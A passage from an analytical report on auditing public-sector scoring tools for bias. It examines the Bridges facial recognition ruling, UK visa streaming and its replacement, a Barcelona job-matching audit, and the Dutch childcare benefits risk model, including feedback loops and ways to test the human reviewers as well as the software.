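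Jain had told the court that a proper study would compare the match scores of men and women, whether or not they set off an alert. A tester can do that without keeping images of strangers' faces by using volunteers whose sex and ethnicity are known.

### The Court of Appeal's answer

The equality duty grew out of the 1999 inquiry report on the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager, which found institutional racism in the police. Parliament responded with a law that required public bodies to consider race equality in their work. The present duty replaced it and also covers other characteristics. The appeal judges said the duty mattered because a policy can look neutral to the body that adopts it and still burden some groups more than others.

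They emphasised six principles from earlier cases, as summarised in Bracking, a 2013 case against the work and pensions secretary:

1. A body must fulfil the duty before and at the time when it considers a policy.
2. It must do so in substance, with rigour and an open mind. Ticking boxes is not enough.
3. It cannot delegate the duty to anyone else.
4. The duty continues after the policy has begun.
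5. If the body lacks relevant material, it must acquire it, which will often mean consulting the groups concerned.
6. If the body has rigorously considered the effects on equality, it is for the body to decide how much weight they deserve.

The fifth principle, which decided much of the case, was not new. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* (Tomlinson, Meers and Somers-Joce, 2023) connects it with a general rule of public law from the Tameside case of the 1970s. In that case, Lord Diplock asked whether a minister had put the right question to himself and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Judges applied similar reasoning to the equality duty in the Brown case of 2008 and the Hurley and Moore case of 2012.

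In Bridges, the Court of Appeal accepted that the duty "does not require the impossible". A public body must take reasonable steps to find out what it may not yet know about how its plans could affect people of different races and sexes. Because the duty exists to stop a body from overlooking such information, the court said the 2019 judges had put "the cart before the horse" when they relied on the absence of evidence.

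#### Human review

The appeal judges gave three reasons why an officer's check did not discharge the duty. First, the duty concerns how a body decides whether to use a tool, and officers check alerts only after that decision. Second, people make mistakes, especially when they identify someone they have never seen before, and English judges have to warn juries about this. Third, Bridges's complaint was that the force had not informed itself about possible bias in the software, and an officer comparing two photographs does not give the force that information.

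Human review can also leave the software's bias uncorrected. Suppose that equal numbers of innocent men and women walk past, the software wrongly flags 50 of the men and 100 of the women, and officers accept one false alert in ten. The police then stop five innocent men and ten innocent women. The officers make errors at the same rate for both sexes and prevent most of the wrongful stops, but an innocent woman is still twice as likely as an innocent man to be stopped. To know how many wrongful stops the check prevents, a force has to measure the officers' error rate, which the court did not attempt to estimate.

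#### The supplier's secrecy

After Bridges sued, the force obtained a statement from Paul Roberts, an executive at an NEC subsidiary. He said the training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, and that NEC took great care over this. He could not release the exact makeup, scale or sources of the data because they were commercially sensitive. Jain answered that nobody could tell from this whether the program was biased.

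The appeal judges declined to choose between the two experts. They noted that the force had obtained the statement in response to the lawsuit, not to fulfil its duty. NEC's wish for secrecy "may be understandable", they said, but it did not enable a public authority to discharge "its own, non-delegable, duty". In their view, South Wales Police had never tried to establish, either itself or through an independent check, that the software was free of unacceptable bias.

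A supplier's general assurance is therefore not enough, even if it is sincere. But the court, like Jain, seems to have treated the training data as essential to a test, which makes testing sound harder than it is. Equal numbers of male and female photographs do not guarantee equal error rates, and a program trained on an uneven set may still make very few errors for anyone. A deployer needs the error rates, which an independent laboratory can measure by running the program on faces from each group, without learning how NEC trained it. The National Physical Laboratory later did this with the same supplier's software.

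The deployer does need permission to run such a test, and should ask for it before signing the contract. According to Squires, Wills and Goulding, the force does not appear to have secured a right to see NEC's training data, even in confidence. If a supplier refuses both disclosure and testing, a deployer that buys the tool anyway will find it hard to argue that it took reasonable steps.

#### Trials

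The appeal judges also rejected a lighter standard for trials. They said that it is, "if anything", all the more important to acquire the relevant information before or during a trial. The force called its Queen Street deployment a trial, but it led to two arrests, which shows why an exemption for trials would be odd.

The judges allowed for information gathered during a trial as well as before it, so a force need not know everything before its first live pilot. But the force has to set up the trial to produce that information. The year of alerts that Edgell reviewed could not provide it because the data included no count of the crowd.

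### How far the ruling reaches

Nobody established that NeoFace Watch was biased. Bridges alleged only that the force had failed to find out whether it was. Chief constable Matt Jukes told the Law Gazette that he was pleased the court had acknowledged "no evidence of bias or discrimination". The Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020) did report no clear evidence that the software was biased, but this is weak reassurance without an adequate test.

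The equality duty also concerns process, not outcome. A police force that measured a difference between groups, considered it rigorously and decided to go ahead might satisfy section 149, though it could still face a separate claim for direct or indirect discrimination. The judges did not say how large a test should be or what difference between groups would be unacceptable.

The judges declared that the force had acted unlawfully. They did not order it to stop using the technology, and the parties had agreed that a declaration was enough. The force did not appeal. *Court of Appeal gives important judgment concerning the use of facial recognition*, from 5 Essex Chambers, where the force's own barristers practised, presented the ruling as a guide to the changes the police needed to make to keep using the technology.

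Bridges also won on two other grounds. The force's policies left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras, so its interference with people's privacy was not "in accordance with the law". Its data protection assessment was deficient because it assumed that there was no unlawful interference with privacy. But the judges held that using the cameras was proportionate, since the possible benefits were great and the effect on Bridges was minor. They refused to multiply that effect by the number of people scanned. Deka Chambers, whose barristers include one of the Home Secretary's lawyers in the case, called his victory "something of a Pyrrhic one" in *Judgment in Bridges* (2020).

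#### How strictly courts apply the duty

Later cases make it uncertain how much enquiry a court will demand. In Bridges, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had "not done all that they reasonably could", and it hoped that other forces would want to satisfy themselves that they had done "everything reasonable" to rule out bias. But Tomlinson and colleagues describe a 2021 case about immigration data in which Mrs Justice Lieven held that a claimant can challenge a failure to enquire only if it was irrational. Under that test, a court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have thought its information sufficient, even if further enquiries would have been sensible.

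South Wales Police might have lost under either legal standard, since it had made no real enquiry into the software's bias before the lawsuit. The difference between the standards matters more for a public body that has run a small or imperfect test. It could well survive a challenge under Lieven's approach even if a better test was available at modest cost.

A 2022 traffic case complicates the position on trials. The London borough of Lambeth had closed some streets to through traffic under experimental orders during the pandemic. A severely disabled resident who depended on her car argued that the council had not properly considered the effect on people like her. Local Government Lawyer's *Court of Appeal rejects public sector equality duty challenge* reports that the judges sided with the council because one purpose of the experiment was to learn how the closures affected disabled people,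 among others, and because the council could lawfully begin before it had finished an equality assessment for each neighbourhood. Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court refuses local resident permission to appeal* reports the decision that ended the case.

Face matching differs from the traffic scheme in the Lambeth case, which a police force could cite in support of learning in use. A tester can measure a face matching program's errors before the first deployment, but no laboratory test can show where displaced traffic will go. Lambeth had also recognised the question and planned to collect data that would help to answer it. The judges warned that a "rolling assessment" is not automatically appropriate for an experiment, and that urgency alone does not excuse a failure to have due regard. The Consultation Institute's *Rolling review of equalities impact can be lawful says Court of Appeal*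 advises authorities not to rely solely on a rolling assessment to meet the duty.

### Whether the duty produces more than paperwork

Critics doubt that a duty to think about equality changes much. In *Burning Bridges* (2021), Zalnieriute argued that the ruling would have little effect on practice and would legitimise the spread of public surveillance. She objected that the court had not demanded transparency about technology that companies shield as trade secrets. The judges told the force that NEC's secrecy was no excuse, but they did not make NEC reveal anything. *Bridges v South Wales Police*, by Megan Goulding, the Liberty solicitor who worked on the case, gives a more favourable account of the duty but lists the publication of test results among the matters still open.

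A force can also evaluate a tool without publishing the results. IT Pro's *UK police fails ethical tests with "unlawful" facial recognition deployments* reported on an audit that found no published evaluation of racial or gender bias in the technology. The Metropolitan Police had evaluated its system internally but had not disclosed the results. The force's reply referred to trials between 2016 and early 2019, before the Bridges appeal, so the audit provides little evidence of how forces behaved after the ruling. It does show why outsiders may find it hard to trust an internal assessment.

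In reply to the general complaint, the Court of Appeal said that good processes are more likely to lead to well-informed decisions and help to make public bodies accountable whatever the outcome. It added that such processes reassure people of every race and sex that a body has considered their interests before acting.

How convincing this is depends on what goes into the process. The April 2017 form was mere paperwork, because the force could have given the same answer about any face matching program, good or bad. An assessment that has to include each group's error rates is different, because the rates may be bad enough that someone has to make a decision. Jukes told the Law Gazette that South Wales Police had commissioned academic analysis of possible bias in 2019 and would use it in responding to the ruling. By the time the force commissioned that analysis, Bridges had sued and it had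 been scanning faces in public for about two years.

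## Whether human review makes up for a faulty score: UK visa streaming

From 2015, the Home Office used software called the Streaming Tool to rate visa applications red, amber or green. An entry clearance officer then granted or refused the visa. The Home Office described the rating as an indication of risk, which left the officer to correct the tool's errors. Visa officers had a harder task than police officers comparing two photographs, because they had to judge whether an applicant would leave the UK on time.

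### What the colours meant

The tool was a database that added up points based on the applicant's nationality, a year of immigration enforcement data about groups of applicants, features such as occupation from local risk profiles, and other details such as age and travel history (Bolt, 2020, *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme*). Bolt was the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, and much of what outsiders know about the tool comes from his reports. The Home Office did not reveal how many points each factor carried.

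Under the Equality Act, discrimination by nationality counts as race discrimination, but a minister can authorise officials to examine applications from certain nationalities more rigorously. The Home Office relied on such an authorisation, which did not make nationality a reason to refuse a visa.

An application's colour determined how quickly staff processed it. Bolt (2017), in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, gives daily targets and results for visit visas at the Croydon centre. The minutes in the table are based on a seven-hour day.

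| Croydon visit visas | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily target per officer | 75 | 35 | 25 |
| Minutes per application | under 6 | 12 | about 17 |
| Applications, January–February 2017 | 13,560 | 3,662 | 6,421 |
| Refused | 3.6% | 18.9% | 51.4% |

Amber and red applications needed more checks, which the Home Office calls enrichment. Staff might verify a document, phone an employer or interview a sponsor in the UK. The colour could also determine who made the decision. In Sheffield, administrative officers decided green and amber applications from students and workers, while executive officers, one grade higher, decided red ones. New officers in Croydon started with green applications.

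Managers' checks also depended on the colour. By 2019, an officer needed a manager's approval to grant a red application, or to refuse a green one when the refusal wasn't based on an extra check or adverse information. An officer whose decision matched the colour usually needed no approval, so following the tool was less work than going against it.

### Whether officers followed the colours

A red visit application in Croydon was 14 times as likely to be refused as a green one. Red applicants may have had weaker cases, or officers may have found more faults because they spent three times as long looking. The colour itself may also have made officers suspicious. Bolt called this confirmation bias, an unconscious tendency to favour evidence that supports the rating. Refusal rates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

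Officers often granted red applications. They granted 49% of them in Croydon in early 2017, and in 2019 staff told Bolt that the figure for African visitors was 55%. He watched an officer grant two linked red applications after checking the evidence of income, employment and purpose. For settlement visas, which let people live in the UK, Croydon granted 72% of red applications but only 62.5% of amber ones. Bolt gives no totals for these, so the difference may come from a handful of cases, but officers do not seem to have simply followed the colours.

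Bolt was more worried about green applications, because he was less sure that officers had assessed each one on its merits. In 2019, they were granting 99.5% of those from African visitors. In late 2016, officers in Istanbul at one point averaged 137 visit decisions a day, or about three minutes each, although the Home Office said that borrowed staff and slightly longer days may have contributed to that figure.

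The files were little help in checking decisions. Of 40 granted visit visas from Croydon, 25 had incomplete or generic notes. Officers had guidance not to keep copies of documents for green applications they granted. The note on one amber application recorded extra checks that nobody had made. When inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to defend them by citing the rating instead of checking it.

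The Home Office also used officers' decisions to judge the tool. An internal review of Indian applications in September 2018 found that officers had granted 65% of those rated red and 88% of those rated amber, and concluded that the criteria "could be tighter". This is reasonable if officers decided independently of the colour. But the more the colour influenced their decisions, the more accurate the tool would appear.

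In Croydon, one question was accidentally deleted from the tool for a time, which turned some applications amber that would normally have been green. The Home Office could have gathered better evidence by comparing their refusal rate with the usual rate for similar applicants, to see what effect the change of colour and the extra checks had. Bolt mentions only the additional work that the deletion caused.

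### The alleged feedback loop

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, and Foxglove, a non-profit that campaigns on technology, argued that the tool helped create the evidence for its own scores. Some steps in their argument are better supported than others.

1. **The tool scored some nationalities as riskier.** Bolt documents this, and according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020), the Home Office confirmed in a letter that nationality was a factor. Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* goes further, saying that people from a secret list of countries automatically got a red rating. Bolt describes a total built from several factors, which neither confirms this nor rules it out.
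2. **Their applicants were refused more often as a result.** Bolt documents the higher refusal rate for red applications, but his figures are by colour and not by nationality. They also leave open how many of the refusals the rating caused.
3. **The refusals then counted against the nationality.** UK Human Rights Blog reports that a nationality could join the list because of many "adverse events", which included refused visas as well as overstaying. Bolt's second report offers partial support. Internal guidance from 2017 named issue rates and previous refusals among the "building blocks" of streaming, though he does not explain how staff used them.
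4. **The nationality therefore stayed on the list.** This is only an allegation. To test it, a researcher would need the list and several years of refusals by nationality and colour, along with the reasons for listing each country.

UK Human Rights Blog likened the tool to reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts itself in response to results. But officials updated this tool's scores, so they could have corrected for the effect if they had measured it.

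The loop can arise even if no officer is prejudiced. Suppose two invented nationalities each have 1,000 applicants, 100 of whom send a forged document. Officers find 20 forgeries in a quick check of the unlisted nationality and 80 in a thorough check of the listed one. The records now show forgery rates of 2% and 8%, which seem to justify the list, and next year's records will show the same. The listed nationality's recorded rate would fall to 2% only if its applicants sent just 25 forgeries, a quarter as many as the other group. A deployer can avoid this by giving a random sample of both groups the same thorough check and basing the scores on that sample.

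Some of the tool's data came from outside the visa office, such as records of people who broke their visa conditions after arriving. These records could weaken the loop because they concern what visitors did rather than what officers expected. But only people who get a visa can break its conditions, and enforcement teams find more breaches in the groups they target. JCWI's Chai Patel made a similar criticism, saying the tool had turned practices such as targeting nationalities for immigration raids into software.

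### A challenge without a ruling

JCWI applied for judicial review in June 2020 with Foxglove's support. Two of JCWI's barristers were from Monckton Chambers, whose *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020) summarises the grounds: the use of nationality was direct race discrimination, the feedback loop made the tool irrational, and the ratings encouraged confirmation bias. The claim about confirmation bias mattered because the minister had authorised only closer scrutiny. If a red rating itself also made refusal more likely, the Home Office was using nationality in a way that the authorisation did not cover.

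Bolt's first report supports this argument less firmly than some accounts suggest. According to UK Human Rights Blog, Foxglove cited the report as stating that the tool had become a "de facto decision-making tool". Bolt had warned only of a risk that it would become one, and the Home Office strongly rebutted even that.

The government's lawyers replied on 3 August, eight days before the Court of Appeal ruled in Bridges. In a letter quoted in *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* (Trendall, 2020), they said the home secretary would suspend the tool from 7 August "pending a redesign of the process" and would consider "issues around unconscious bias and the use of nationality", but that she did not accept the allegations. They attributed the timing to the low number of visa applications during the pandemic. Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office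 to abandon "racist visa algorithm"* adds that the Home Office promised equality and data protection impact assessments, and a redesign by 30 October.

Foxglove called the case the first successful judicial review of a British government algorithm. The challengers got the tool withdrawn, but no court ruled on their arguments, so the case sets no precedent on whether a human decision can make it lawful to use a score based partly on nationality.

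### What replaced the tool

Neal (2023), in *An inspection of visit visa operations*, describes the replacement. Neal had succeeded Bolt as chief inspector. At first, staff checked by hand whether an applicant met at least three of four conditions:

- recent travel to the UK or Ireland, or recent residence in one of a group of European countries
- a trip that cost no more than 10% of their annual income
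- two years in work, for the applicant or whoever was paying
- a planned stay of less than a month

Applicants who met three criteria were classed as "non-complex" and went to an administrative officer, while the rest were classed as "complex" and went to an executive officer. Nationality played no part in the sorting for a little over a year, until revised guidance brought back a list of nationalities for closer examination on 30 October 2021. In November, the Home Office automated much of the sorting with a database called the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS).

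A nationality can join the new list because of its number of asylum claims or its rate of refusal under two rules about false statements and deception. Refusals can therefore still affect the list, but refusals for lack of money do not count. The forgery example still applies, because officers find deception in the applications they check for it. Neal reports that Croydon identified 80 to 100 forgeries in one week among applications that CARS had sent for extra checks, a notable increase on earlier numbers. This shows that the checks find forgeries, but not whether CARS picks the right applications to check.

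CARS also uses risk profiles, which combine nationality with other features. Neal's inspectors saw 41 profiles, covering 21 nationalities, that sent applicants to the complex route. One applied to everyone of a certain nationality who sought a six-month visa at a particular centre, because about 6% of such applicants had claimed asylum after getting a visa. The other 94% faced the same scrutiny. The profile required no specific check, and the inspectors struggled to see how it would address the risk.

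#### How the Home Office and the inspectors checked it

The Home Office wrote equality impact assessments for CARS and its risk profiles. The inspectors read ten of the profile assessments and found them generally very good, with real analysis of which groups each profile would affect, but five cited Wikipedia for statistics. The assessment of CARS as a whole was about six months overdue for review and omitted an age rule that staff were already using.

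The inspectors also checked the routing of 100 applications made on a single day. CARS had misrouted one, and officers should have re-routed three others after looking at them. This is a good result, but it shows only that the database usually followed its rules. Measuring how often the rules themselves were wrong would require counting the "complex" applicants who turned out to be genuine visitors and the "non-complex" applicants who did not.

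The inspectors read the notes on the same 100 decisions to see whether the routing had influenced officers. They found no sign of influence in 81. In the other 19, the officer had written that they had taken account of the routing, which staff said was standard wording. Several officers said they never looked at the routing result. Neal concluded that the ethical issues with the old tool had been "designed out", but this evidence is too weak to support that conclusion, because people cannot report a bias they are unaware of and are unlikely to record one in a file.

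Administrative officers were clearly willing to overrule CARS. Of the applications received worldwide on 1 November 2022, CARS first classed about 3,620 as non-complex, and officers passed 529 of these, or one in seven, to a more senior colleague. They did so even though re-routed cases did not count towards their daily target and they rarely heard whether the senior officer agreed. Without that feedback, they could not learn which of their doubts were justified. Some of the corrections were also not independent of the tool, because the officers who made them knew the risk profiles and applied them from memory.

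Even if officers decided every application correctly, they could not undo all the effects of the routing. About 48% of complex applications took more than 15 working days, compared with 7.5% of non-complex ones. A genuine visitor could be granted a visa but receive it after the wedding they meant to attend.

The Home Office (2023) accepted all five of Neal's recommendations and made CARS permanent. It reviewed the risk profiles, decided that none needed changing and set new review dates. It also introduced fortnightly meetings about the tool's performance and a new framework for checking decisions. Its response contains no figures on how often the ratings are wrong or how often officers correct them.

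### An audit of software and staff together

The same difficulty arises when officials use a search tool instead of a risk score. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, reports an audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, by Eticas. Staff at the agency use a commercial platform, TalentClue, to find candidates for employers. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between 2017 and 2022, and followed them through seven stages:

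1. An employer sends in a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to a member of staff.
3. That person chooses filters and keywords.
4. The platform searches its database.
5. It returns a list of matching profiles.
6. The member of staff picks a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews and hires.

Testing only the final result would have revealed little wrong. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which was not a statistically significant difference. But for full-time jobs, 9.0% of women reached the shortlist, compared with 11.9% of men. The women's rate was 76% of the men's, below the 80% that American regulators use as a warning sign. For part-time jobs, women did slightly better than men. In property and architecture, women made up 27% of matched candidates but under 15% of the shortlist.

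These gaps do not prove discrimination. The data did not include candidates' skills, qualifications or work experience, so the auditors could not compare equally suitable men and women. They also could not tell how much of each gap came from the candidates, the platform or the staff. TalentClue did not disclose how it ranks people. The agency had not recorded which keywords its staff chose, which candidates the search left out or why someone missed the shortlist.

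The remedy depends on where the gap arises. If the platform ranks women too low, the agency needs a different setting or supplier, but if staff pass over women whom the platform has ranked fairly, changing the software will not help. The gap between men and women also shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no record of a deliberate change to the system. It was not possible to tell why from five years of data, because nobody had set up the process to answer that question.

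### How to test the officials as well

A deployer that relies on human review can test whether the rating influences officers before the tool affects anyone. In a shadow run, testers can give copies of the same application to two officers and show only one the rating. If both have the same time and documents, any consistent difference in their refusals comes from the rating. Testers can also switch some of the colour ratings at random to see whether officers grant a weak application because it is rated green or refuse a good one because it is rated red.

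This measures how far officers follow the tool, but not how often they are right. To measure that, testers need prepared files with known answers, such as a sound application with a red rating and a forged one with a green rating. They can then count how many of each kind of mistake the officers correct. The two figures may be very different, because Bolt's evidence suggests that Croydon's officers thought harder about reds than about greens. Testers should slip these files into an ordinary day's work, with the usual targets, because an officer who knows it is a test and has 20 minutes may catch a forgery that they would miss in six.

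A live pilot can then hide the rating from officers in a random half of cases while leaving the extra checks in place. Croydon had enough applications to do this. With the 6,421 red-rated applications from two months split in half, a difference of five percentage points in refusal rates would have been clearly distinguishable from chance. A separate comparison, with the extra checks done on only some applications, would show whether the checks find enough to justify the delay.

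Managers also need to review a random sample of decisions that agree with the tool. If they look mainly at disagreements, as the visa managers did, they will miss cases where the tool and the officer made the same mistake. For each case, the deployer should record the rating, whether the officer saw it, what the officer decided and why.

Finally, the deployer should look for outcomes that do not depend on an official's opinion. The Home Office held passenger data that could show whether a visitor had left on time, so it could have compared overstaying among the red, amber and green applicants to whom it gave visas. It could not do the same for people it refused, because they had no visa to overstay. A partial solution is to assign similar applications at random to officers who differ in how readily they refuse. The more lenient officers will admit some people whom stricter officers would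 have refused, and the department can use the passenger data to check how many of them left on time.

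## Whether past decisions can show that a tool is right: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority also relied on its officials' past decisions to judge a tool, and many of those decisions turned out to be wrong. From 2013, its benefits office used a model trained on those decisions to choose which claims to check. In the wider scandal over childcare benefit, the authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and in January 2021 the government resigned. By that June, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 in compensation, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

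### How the model chose whom to check

The Netherlands pays childcare benefit in advance and works out afterwards what each family was entitled to, so a mistake that nobody notices for a year can leave parents with a large debt. The benefits office built its risk classification model to find mistakes before paying, and used it for childcare and housing benefit from April 2013 to November 2019. The fullest accounts of how the model worked are a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, and a 2021 letter to parliament from the finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën), *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*.

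Each month, the model compared new applications and changes to existing ones with examples of correct and incorrect applications. It gave each one a score between 0 and 1, based on several dozen indicators, such as income, debts from earlier benefits, whether the parent had a partner and how far the family lived from the nursery. One indicator was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". A no raised the score, and a Dutch citizen with a second nationality counted as a yes. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2.

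Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores. An employee told the data protection authority that they reviewed the top 100 each month, but the number depended on how many staff were free, and later counts imply an average of over 360 a month for childcare benefit alone. The reviewers did not see the score or know why the model had selected a case, which was an improvement on UK visa streaming, where officers saw the colour rating. During the review, new applicants had to wait for their money, sometimes for months, while existing claimants kept getting the old amount without the increase they had asked for.

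At first, most of the examples came from applications that officials had already reviewed by hand. A second letter, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* of 8 December 2021, reports that the office also took cases from the forerunner of its fraud register as examples of risk. The office later added the outcomes of reviews that the model had triggered, which made possible the kind of loop that campaigners alleged in visa streaming. Further examples came from people on a watch list, whose applications all went to an official. About half the people in the fraud register were on this list, and the ministry could not explain why some were and others were not.

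Staff had two reasons for including citizenship as an indicator. A criminal gang had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands, claimed benefits in their names and kept most of the money. Staff had also found more mistakes in applications from people without Dutch nationality, who sometimes had trouble applying. The second reason justified clearer forms more than extra checks. When the office improved its help for applicants, partly by offering it in other languages, the indicator gradually lost its predictive value. The ministry says only that the help may have contributed.

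### What the tax authority tested

In 2013, staff tested each proposed indicator for a statistical link with correct and incorrect applications and kept those that helped to predict errors. They did not establish why the indicators were linked to errors. In later years, the office evaluated whether the software worked, how reviewers handled cases and what the checks yielded. Yield was a poor measure of success. Amnesty International reports that the authority had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, so wrongly reclaimed money would have counted in the model's favour.

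The ministry accepts that the office gave too little thought to the model's purpose and its output as a whole. Staff began to consider these in 2018, but they did not really look at whom the model selected until an advisory committee asked in late 2019. Nobody had assessed the model's effects on human rights before the office started using it. The office adopted a privacy assessment in March 2021, eight months after it permanently shut the model down for failing to meet data protection law. It had no records of how it trained the model before March 2016, so Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could not verify the tax authority's statement that it had used the citizenship indicator since 2013.

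In 2013, the deputy national ombudsman questioned the indicator and, after hearing the office's explanation, warned it that the rules, though not discriminatory in design, could be discriminatory in practice. The office could have checked this by counting, but officials published such a count for 2015 to 2019 only in April 2022, in *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*.

| Childcare benefit | Selected for review | All recipients |
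|---|---|---|
| Without Dutch nationality | 21% | 4% |
| With a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Applicant's average income | €14,948 | €38,485 |

On these figures, a recipient without Dutch nationality was about six times as likely as a Dutch recipient to face a review. A fair tool might also have produced some of this gap, because families on low incomes receive the highest benefits and so risk the largest debts. But the office could make this comparison without labels, because every month it had a list of the people selected and a list of all recipients.

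Staff dropped the nationality indicator from the childcare model in October 2018, but applicants without Dutch nationality were still overrepresented among the highest scores. In a month of 2019 that officials examined for the advisory committee, they made up 21% of the 1,000 highest-scoring applicants and under 5% of the rest. Other indicators could stand in for nationality, including the time since an applicant's citizen service number became active, which the office used to work out how long somebody had been in the country. The median was two years among those selected and 28 years among all recipients.

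In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found the use of citizenship unlawful and discriminatory. Many foreigners who live legally in the Netherlands are entitled to childcare benefit, so citizenship alone is weak evidence of whether a claim is valid. The office could have used an indicator that combined nationality with residence status. The authority did not find enough evidence of racial discrimination, whereas Amnesty calls the practice racial profiling. In December 2021, the authority fined the finance minister a total of €2.75 million for the indicator and other unlawful uses of nationality, such as keeping Dutch citizens' second nationalities on file.

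### How much of the harm came from the model

A high score brought a family to an official's attention, but much of the damage came from the decisions that followed. Until October 2019, the benefits office applied the law so strictly that a parent who had failed to pay a small part of their own share of the nursery fees could lose the whole benefit and have to repay what they had received. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted this reading until then. If the office had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt exceeded €3,000, it assumed intent or gross negligence without checking and refused to let the parent repay in instalments.

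Many families came under suspicion without the model. Fraud teams investigated childcare organisations that they suspected of arranging false claims, and officials then reviewed the parents who used those organisations. According to Ministerie van Financiën, the teams did not use the model for this. They could still discriminate. Amnesty describes how an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. However, the 2022 analysis found that the office had added the model's scores to the assessments of a screening team that helped start such investigations.

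*Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* allows a rough estimate of the share of the scandal's victims whom the model selected for review. Between 2014 and 2019, the model sent about 80,000 people to review, 20,000 of them for childcare benefit. About 5,400 of the 80,000 were later recognised as victims. Even compared with only the 19,000 parents who had received compensation by mid-2021, that is less than 30%. The figures leave out 2013, for which the records are incomplete, and any harm that came from sharing the scores.

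The benefits office also looked at whether reviewers treated the model's cases more harshly than others. For *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), staff who had not worked on the model's cases went through 1,200 of its files and 1,200 that the office had selected in other ways. Two professors checked the design and the results. The staff found no sign of harsher treatment. In the childcare files, reviewers had sent a reminder to 71 of the 221 people in the model's cases who had not fully answered a first letter, compared with 14 of 197 in the comparison group.

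This is reassuring about how reviewers handled the cases the model selected, but it does not show that the model was sound. The staff deliberately did not judge whether the model had picked the right people or whether the decisions were correct. If all reviews were harsh, a model that sends more foreigners to review still exposes more of them to harm.

A parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy was more critical in its February 2024 report. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* summarises the inquiry's findings that the model lacked statistically relevant indicators and any correction for bias, and that its use led to unequal treatment and stigma. The inquiry also found that the office had built the model to find applications with mistakes, but in practice confused the risk of a mistake with the risk of fraud.

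### Why an accuracy test would have missed the fault

This model would probably have passed an ordinary retrospective test. Officials stopped or lowered the benefit in 63% of the childcare reviews it triggered, left it unchanged in 30% and raised it in 7%. If testers had taken the 63% as the share of correct flags, they would have thought the model was doing well.

A stopped benefit does not prove that the claim was wrong. Reviewers wrote to the applicant in about 18,300 childcare cases, and in 43% of these they received no documents. In nearly two-thirds of the cases where they stopped the benefit, they had sent a letter but no reminder. The Dutch Ministry of Finance admits that the office wrongly corrected benefits when parents did not send their documents or when its own staff did not record them properly. Such cases could then be used to train the model as examples of incorrect applications.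 If parents who struggled to read Dutch answered fewer letters, the model would have learned to associate people like them with incorrect claims, and a test against the same decisions would have counted those predictions as correct.

Labels can also mislead even when reviewers judge every file correctly. In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 claimants each include 100 with faulty claims. Officials investigate 200 people chosen at random from the first group and 400 from the second, and find 20 and 40 faulty claims respectively. The records treat everyone else's claims as sound. Two tools each flag 300 people, and neither can tell a faulty claim from a sound one. One tool flags 150 people in each group, while the other flags all 300 from the second group.

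| Average result | 150 flags in each group | 300 flags in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| Faults among those flagged, according to the records | 9 | 12 |
| Actual faults among those flagged | 30 | 30 |
| Sound claims flagged in the first group | 135 | 0 |
| Sound claims flagged in the second group | 135 | 270 |

Both tools find the same number of faults, but the second looks a third better when tested against the records. It has learned only whom officials preferred to investigate, and it puts the whole burden of investigation on one group. A larger test set would not help, because the records would still be missing more of the first group's faults than of the other's.

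A tester could avoid this error by using only the claims that officials investigated, since 10% of those are faulty in both groups. But this works only because the officials chose claims at random within each group. If they needed stronger grounds to investigate the first group than the second, a higher share of the first group's investigated claims would be faulty. The method would also fail if the examples of faulty claims came from a different source than the sound ones. The benefits office took some of its first examples of risk from a fraud register, so any group that officials had reported too readily would have appeared too often in those examples.

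### Random checks and what they cost

The remedy is to investigate a random sample of all claims, without telling reviewers which ones were chosen this way. The results show how common faults are in each group, how many the model misses and whether it finds more of them than random selection would. The 2022 analysis recommended random samples and control groups for future models. The benefits office had reviewed some randomly chosen applications over the years, but it used them as further training examples.

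Comparing groups takes many reviews. Suppose 5% of claims are faulty. People without Dutch nationality made up 4% of recipients, so a simple random sample of 1,000 would include about 40 of them, with perhaps two faulty claims among them, which is too few for a comparison. The office would have needed a separate sample from each group. With 1,000 people in each, it could usually have distinguished a fault rate of 5% from one of 8%, but not from one of 6%. Those 2,000 reviews would have taken all of its capacity for childcare reviews for more than five months, or four and a half years if it had set aside one review in ten. Each random check also replaces a check on a high-scoring claim, where a real overpayment may keep growing.

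The check also burdens families. At a fault rate of 5%, 1,900 of the 2,000 people would have sound claims, and under the rules of the time, one of them could have lost everything over a missing receipt. The office should therefore keep paying people in the sample during the check and phone those who do not reply. A second official should decide doubtful cases without seeing the first decision. If the reviewers follow the usual procedure, they will repeat the same mistakes, and random selection will make the results look more trustworthy than they are.

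### Rotterdam and the student grant checks

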